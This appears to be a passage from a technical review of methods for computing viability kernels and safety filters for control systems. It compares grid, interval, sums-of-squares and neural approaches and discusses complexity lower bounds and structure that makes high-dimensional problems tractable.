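The program tried only three turning rates, so a cell it marked as doomed might be safe for a car that can also turn at other rates. The cells it marked as safe are guaranteed safe only at moments 0.3 time units apart. Between two of these moments, a car driving straight could cut about 0.01 units into the obstacle, whose radius is 1.3.

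On a related task, in which the system must also reach a target, the method classified between 88% and 97.7% of the state space for systems with two to four variables. With five variables, it ran out of memory at 18 gigabytes after classifying 11.5% of the state space.

### The methods compared

The table lists what each method guarantees for a correct model. "Invariant" means the inner set is controlled invariant, and "any" means the guarantee holds at every resolution, polynomial degree or proven error bound.

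| Method | Guaranteed side | Resolution | Kind of guarantee | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid algorithm, full thickening | outer | any | proved | infinite |
| Grid algorithm, no thickening | neither | none | none | infinite |
| Grid algorithm, rounding error as an opponent | inner, invariant | any | proved | infinite |
| Level sets on a grid | neither | only in the limit | proved convergence | usually finite |
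| Bounds on every cell | both | any | proved | infinite |
| Interval boxes | both | any | proved | infinite |
| Polytopes and ellipsoids, linear systems | inner | any | proved | finite |
| Implicit sets, linear systems | inner | any | proved | infinite |
| Sums of squares, outer version | outer | any | proved | infinite |
| Sums of squares, inner versions | inner, invariant | any | proved | infinite |
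| Neural value function, unchecked | neither | none | none | usually finite |
| Neural value function, proven residual bound | both | any | proved | finite |
| Neural value function, tested by simulation | inner, except for a small share | any | statistical | finite |
| Neural barrier function, verified | inner, invariant | any | proved | infinite |

Two of these rows, the cell bounds and the grid kernel that Liniger and Lygeros computed by treating rounding error as an adversarial disturbance, refer to a discrete-time model. For linear systems, shape methods can compute both inner and outer approximations of backward reachable sets, which are related to viability kernels. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) does this in polynomial time and allows for disturbances.

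An inner or outer approximation can be valid at any resolution and still be far from the viability kernel, because the constraint set K is always a valid outer approximation and the empty set is always a valid inner one. A guarantee therefore needs an accompanying measure of accuracy, usually volume.

### Five per cent along each axis

Suppose a computed set has the same shape as the kernel but is 5% too small or too large along every axis.

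| State dimension n | Volume if 5% too small | Volume if 5% too large |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% of the kernel | 1.3 times the kernel |
| 13 | 51% | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 36% | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 0.6% | 131 times |

To keep 90% of the volume, an inner set can be at most 0.5% too small along each axis for n = 20, and 0.1% for n = 100. The permitted error shrinks roughly like 1/n, so the number of grid points per axis must grow with n. In the running example with c = 0.5, if the error is one grid step, keeping 90% takes about 116 points per axis for three variables and 230 for six, or 1.6 million and 150 trillion points in total. At a fixed volume accuracy, the total number of grid points therefore grows faster than exponentially with n.

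Whether the missing volume matters depends on where the system goes. With 100 copies of the running example, an inner set that ends at 0.475 instead of 0.5 in each coordinate contains only 0.6% of the kernel's volume. But if each coordinate varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 in normal operation, the state is inside the inner set 99.98% of the time, and a safety filter would hardly ever intervene.

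A high volume score can be just as misleading. In 20 dimensions, the central half-size cube makes up about a millionth of the kernel's volume, so an inner set that left it out would keep 99.9999% of the volume. But if each coordinate again varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the system spends about 78% of its time in that cube.

The states near the edge matter when the ordinary controller keeps pushing the system towards its limits, as a racing planner does. The system then spends much of its time where the filter acts, and even a thin layer of false-safe states can cause a failure. For a filter, it is more useful to know how far the computed edge is from the true one, how often the filter overrides a typical controller, and how many trajectories fail. The last two depend on the task, so they must be remeasured when it changes.

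### Outside every guarantee

These proofs apply to the model, so the inner and outer guarantees can both fail if the model is wrong. If the control in the running example is weaker than modelled, an inner set can contain false-safe states. If it is stronger, with a true c of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the outer set wrongly rules out the states between 0.5 and 0.55, and an operator who trusted it might give up on a system that could still be saved.

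K can also be wrong or incomplete. For the braking car, K accounts only for the wall ahead, so a filter that brakes at 8 metres per second squared keeps the state in K even if a lorry is close behind.

Methods that allow for disturbances assume a range for them. Suppose a disturbance w adds to the velocity in the running example, so x' = x + 0.5u + w, and the designer assumes that w stays between −0.05 and 0.05. The kernel is then [−0.45, 0.45]. If w instead equals 0.1 for one time unit, a state that starts at 0.45 drifts to 0.536 even under the strongest inward control. From there, no control can keep the state within the constraints, even if the disturbance stops.

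Assuming a range of 0.1 from the start would have excluded this state, because the kernel would shrink to [−0.4, 0.4]. That would remove a ninth of the certified set for a single copy, and more than nine tenths for 20 copies, each with its own disturbance.

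## When the exponential cost can be avoided

The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but this doesn't prove that every method of computing a viability kernel needs exponentially more computation. For broad classes of problems, mathematicians have proved exponential lower bounds that apply to all methods, including those that don't use a grid. Most high-dimensional results in this field concern narrower classes, where the equations or constraints have a special form.

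### A bump between the queried points

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider a system that moves in random steps through the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, with m control variables. Each step has a cost, and later costs are discounted by a factor α < 1 per step. The task is to find the lowest expected total cost from every starting state, to within an error ε. Information about the problem is available only through queries. Each query specifies a state, a control and a possible next state, and returns the cost of the step and the probability density of that next state. The cost and density functions are both Lipschitz.

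For small ε, any method that always succeeds needs at least

C / ((1 − α)ε)^(2n+m)

queries in the worst case, where C depends on n and m but not on ε or α. With three state variables and one control, halving the error multiplies this number by 2⁷ = 128. If the system also forgets its starting state quickly, a multigrid method, which works on successively finer grids, needs only a constant multiple of the minimum. For that class of problems, the exponential cost is therefore not the fault of grids.

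The proof uses an adversary who alters the problem wherever the method made no queries. In the original problem, every next state is equally likely, and the cost of a step is the first coordinate of the current state. The adversary divides the space of queries into cells of side δ. If the number of queries is less than a quarter of the number of cells, most cells contain no query. In some of these empty cells, the adversary slightly raises the probability of moving to a low-cost state, and in others lowers the probability of moving to a high-cost state by the same total amount.

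All the method's queries return the same answers, so its result is the same too. But a controller can now steer towards low-cost states, which lowers the true cost by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α). If this reduction is more than 2ε, no single result can be within ε of both the original and the lowered cost. The cells must therefore be small, and there are δ^−(2n+m) of them.

Chow and Tsitsiklis also said that the bound applies to finding a nearly optimal control rule. In their *Errata* (2007), they call this claim "most likely to be true" but acknowledge that their short argument did not prove it.

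### The same trick for a viability kernel

The theorem does not cover viability kernels, which depend on whether a trajectory ever breaks a limit rather than on an average cost. The exponent would also differ, because the 2n comes from a probability density over pairs of states, while the velocity f(x, u) of a deterministic system depends on only n + m variables. But an adversary can hide a bump in f, just as in the density.

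Suppose every state x in K = [−1, 1]ⁿ drifts along the first axis at speed 0.05, with no control. Every state eventually leaves K, so the kernel is empty. Now choose a point a, and let d be the largest difference between corresponding coordinates of x and a. Where d is less than 0.1, change the speed to d − 0.05. The drift now stops at d = 0.05, so states that start directly upstream of a come to rest there and stay in K forever.

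The change affects only a cube of side 0.2, and 10ⁿ such cubes fit side by side in K. A method that evaluates f at fewer than 10ⁿ points misses at least one cube, so it can't determine whether the kernel is empty. With 13 variables, a method needs at least 10¹³ evaluations. The velocity is no steeper than in the running example, so sudden jumps in f don't cause the difficulty.

This bound depends on measuring errors by distance. The hidden part of the kernel fills at most 0.05ⁿ⁻¹ of K, so a user who cares only about volume could ignore it.

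The bound also assumes that f is a black box. A program given the formula "speed 0.05 everywhere" could immediately determine that the kernel is empty. But having the formulas is not always enough. If x' = 0, the kernel is K itself, and K can be defined by a list of conditions such as "at least one of x₁, −x₄ and x₇ is 0.5 or more". If we read positive numbers as true and negative ones as false, K is nonempty exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for all such cases would prove that P = NP.

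### Sampling only the endpoints

Newer lower bounds apply to methods that simulate trajectories and record their endpoints. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many endpoints are needed to estimate a forward reachable set, the set of states that a system without a control can occupy after time T. The estimate must be within a distance r of the true set everywhere.

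Their extended paper, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), allows starting sets with corners and gives a sharper bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, any method that uses only independent endpoints needs at least

(e^(μT) R / 2r)ⁿ / (ρκ)

of them in the worst case. Here μ is a bound on the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. The number ρ is smaller if the sampling neglects some regions, and κ is smaller if the set has sharp corners. Simply keeping all the endpoints as the estimate comes within a factor of about 2 · 4ⁿ of this minimum.

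Without the control, the running example has μ = 1. For a horizon of 3, with R = 1 and r = 0.1, each added dimension multiplies the bound by about 100. If trajectories converge instead, μ is negative and a longer horizon makes the task easier.

Lin and Bansal's simulation test avoids this growth, but only because it doesn't bound how far the errors extend. The new bound shows that no way of processing the same endpoints can avoid the exponential growth, but it doesn't cover methods that use the equations of motion, and it isn't about viability kernels.

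### What approximate information can prove

Even with unlimited time, a program cannot always find a good inner approximation. Collins (2007), in *Optimal Semicomputable Approximations to Reachable and Invariant Sets*, studies discrete-time systems and programs that receive increasingly accurate approximations of the dynamics and of K. If K is closed and bounded and the dynamics are reasonably well behaved, a program can compute outer approximations that converge to the viability kernel. If failure from a state is unavoidable, it happens within a finite number of steps, and sufficiently accurate calculations will prove it.

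Inner approximations are harder because a viable state must be able to stay in K forever, and an arbitrarily small change to the system can destroy that ability. Collins uses the system that moves x to 2x, with K = [0, 1], where only the state 0 is viable. If the system instead moves x to 2x + ε, for a tiny positive ε, every state in K grows until it leaves K, so the kernel is empty. At any finite accuracy, the program can't exclude such an ε, so it can never confirm that 0 is viable.

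A program can find inner approximations of what Collins calls the robust viability kernel, and he proves that no program can do better in general from approximate information. This kernel is the union of all closed, bounded sets inside K in which every point has a control that leads into the set's interior. For the running example in discrete time, it is the interval from −c to c without its endpoints. For the point rotating in a disc, it is empty, for the same reason that the interval method found no seed there. That method's failure was therefore unavoidable with only approximate information.

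A program with the exact formula can do better. For the rotating point, it can prove that the whole disc is viable because x² + y² never changes. Collins warns that results that depend on exact formulas may not be physically meaningful, since a real system never matches its formula exactly.

For linear systems with some margin, *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) builds that margin into the recursion by requiring each step to land at least a fixed distance inside the current set. Once a pass moves the edge by no more than that distance, the new set is controlled invariant. The recursion always reaches this point after finitely many passes. In the running example with c = 0.5, a time step of 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, it stops after 19 passes with [−0.494, 0.494].

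### Fewer coordinates and separate parts

The lower bounds apply to the hardest problems in a class, so a method can do much better on problems with a suitable structure. The simplest case is a system with more variables than it needs. The two-aircraft problem, for instance, went from six variables to three when it was written in relative coordinates. This reduction would not work if the aircraft also had to avoid a mountain, because their absolute positions would then matter.

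Another possibility is to split the system into parts. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, prove that the kernel of a linear system is exactly the product of its parts' kernels under three conditions:

- No part's state affects another part's motion.
- Each part has its own controls, with their own limits.
- K is a product of separate limits on the parts.

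The n-dimensional running example meets all three conditions, so finding its kernel takes no more work in a thousand dimensions than in one. If six variables split into two groups of three, two grids with 100 points per axis have 2 million points in total, while a single six-dimensional grid would have 10¹².

Their counterexample shows why separate controls matter. Let x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = x₂ − u, with u and both states between −1 and 1. Each state alone can be kept within its limits from any starting point, so the product of the separate kernels is the whole square. But keeping x₁ at 1 requires u = −1, while keeping x₂ at 1 requires u = 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially whatever u is, unless it starts at zero, so the true kernel is only the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, which has no area.

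When the parts interact, Kaynama and Oishi change coordinates to get a more suitable structure, then combine the parts' kernels into an inner approximation. Their largest example has six variables. For nonlinear systems with independent parts, *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows how to reconstruct the full solution exactly from the parts' solutions.

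### Systems with a best control

For the braking car, more distance and less speed are always better, and full braking is always the best control. A single simulation of full braking therefore shows whether a state is viable, without searching over controls or storing a grid. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio, 2020) extends this idea to systems whose states have a suitable partial order. If one state is at least as good as another, it must remain so when both use the same controls. A smaller set of controls must also do at least as well as the full set, and any state better than an allowed one must also be allowed.

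The theorem applies to a four-variable model of dengue mosquitoes, which tracks larvae and adults with and without *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes mosquitoes less able to transmit the virus. The control is the release of larvae infected with *Wolbachia*. A state counts as better if it has more infected mosquitoes and fewer uninfected ones. If the only limit is a cap on uninfected adults, releasing as many infected larvae as possible is always best, so one simulation is again enough to determine whether a state is viable.

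Many systems have no such ordering. In the running example, pushing left helps near x = 1 but does harm near x = −1, so no control is always best. Although a single simulation can test a state in any number of dimensions, mapping the whole kernel may still take very many tests.

### The Hopf formula

For some Hamilton–Jacobi equations, a program can calculate the value at one state without calculating it anywhere else. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, use a formula due to Hopf. Suppose the available velocities are the same at every state, and the aim is to make a convex function J of the final state as small as possible. With time t remaining, the best achievable value is

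φ(x, t) = max over v of [ v·x − J*(v) − tH(v) ].

Here H depends only on the slopes v, and J*(v) is the largest value of v·x − J(x) over all x. When H is also convex, the calculation is a convex optimisation with n unknowns. Darbon and Osher report times between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ seconds per state on a laptop. They describe the growth with dimension as apparently polynomial, based on tests rather than a proof.

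For example, let the state move in any direction at speed up to 1, with J = (|x|² − 1)/2, which is zero or less in the unit ball. The formula gives φ = ((|x| − t)² − 1)/2 when |x| is greater than t. The state can therefore reach the ball in time t if it starts with |x| ≤ 1 + t, and the calculation is the same in any dimension.

Linear dynamics need a change of variables first. In the running example, z = e^(−t)x changes only through the control, at the rate ce^(−t)u. Over a horizon T, the control can therefore move z by at most c(1 − e^(−T)). The state ends inside K only if |z| is at most e^(−T), which requires

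|x₀| ≤ c + (1 − c)e^(−T).

This is the boundary of the finite-horizon kernel found earlier. Checking only the final state is enough here because a trajectory that leaves K can't return. For most viability problems, the formula would also have to include the constraints at earlier times.

Nonlinear systems need a further approximation. The Koopman approach makes the equations linear by adding functions of the state as new variables. For x' = −x and y' = y + x², adding w = x² gives w' = −2w and y' = y + w, so all three equations are linear. Most systems need infinitely many added functions, and using only finitely many introduces an error. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) combines this approach with Hopf's formula for nonlinear systems with an opponent.

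### Small networks for large problems

Neural networks avoid storing a grid, but they save computation only if a reasonably small network can represent V. For n copies of the running example, one can. At a fixed remaining time s, V is the smallest of 4n linear functions, four for each coordinate:

1 ± xᵢ and 1 − c + ceˢ ± eˢxᵢ.

A network that computes these functions and takes their minimum represents V exactly. For 20 copies, it computes 80 functions, whereas a grid would need 10⁴⁰ points.

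Hopf's formula generalizes this result by writing the solution as a maximum of linear functions of x and t. If m slopes v are enough, a network needs about m(n + 2) numbers, but m may grow exponentially with n. If the target is a cube and each coordinate has its own control, 2n + 1 slopes are enough. A ball needs exponentially many slopes for a fixed accuracy, just as a polytope needs exponentially many faces to approximate a ball. However, a network that first squares the coordinates can represent a ball easily. *A Computationally Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Formula for State-Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Darbon and Meng on network architectures that can represent the solutions of certain high-dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi equations.

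Training may not find good weights even when they exist. For the vertical drone, DeepReach learned the wrong function until Feng and colleagues added labels from simulations. A network could therefore represent the function well, and the earlier failure came from training.

Proving that training has succeeded is a separate problem. Lee and colleagues quote a theorem that bounds the error in a time slice of their method, given the largest error in fitting the network's targets. With their settings, a largest fitting error of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.4 in the slice, even if the controls are perfect. The largest fitting error is also unknown, since the program checks only sampled states. A proof would be easy for the independent copies because one can check each coordinate separately. Proofs for networks without such a structure have so far covered only a few variables.

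### Do real systems have enough structure?

The table gives the largest systems reported for several approaches, with the property that made each computation manageable.

| Approach | State variables | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Level sets on a full grid | 5, or 7 on very coarse grids | nothing special |
| Yes-or-no grid on a graphics processor | 6 | nothing special |
| Splitting into parts | 6 | linear dynamics that divide into smaller systems |
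| Neural network, quadrotor | 13 | symmetry around the obstacle |
| Random samples, rocket game | 45 | solving one state at a time, with no known answer to compare |
| Neural network, pursuit game | 50 | 25 independent pairs |
| Neural network, publisher and subscribers | 80 | subscribers that separate once the publisher's path is known |
| Implicit sets | 200 | linear dynamics, convex limits and no disturbance |

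The 80-dimensional result comes from *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). Since each control is normally best at one of its limits, the program tries both limits of one control at a time and keeps the one that leads to the better value. With 39 controls, this takes 78 evaluations, whereas trying every combination of limits would take about 550 billion.

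They also trained a safety filter with more than 16,000 inputs for a model racing car, and it worked on a real car and on new tracks. The inputs are observations of the car and its surroundings, and the car itself has only a handful of state variables. The result therefore shows that a network can extract the relevant information from a large input, but it does not show that a network can solve a 16,000-dimensional control problem.

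Many practical systems probably have structure that makes the exponential cost avoidable. Engineers design many machines in parts with separate controls, and physical laws often do not depend on absolute position or direction. A vehicle's equations also usually fit on a page, whereas the adversary's worst-case problems contain a bump that no short description would reveal.

We can't tell from the benchmarks how common such structure is, because they are not a random sample of real systems. Researchers need a correct answer to measure errors in 40 or 80 dimensions, and they can usually compute one only if the problem has structure they can exploit. The benchmarks therefore mostly have such structure, and good results on them are little evidence that a method will work on a large system without it.

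Researchers could at least make the shortcut harder to find, for example by rotating the coordinates of the 20 independent copies so that every control affects every variable and K becomes a tilted cube. The exact kernel would still be known, as a smaller cube with the same tilt, but a method could no longer succeed by treating each variable separately.
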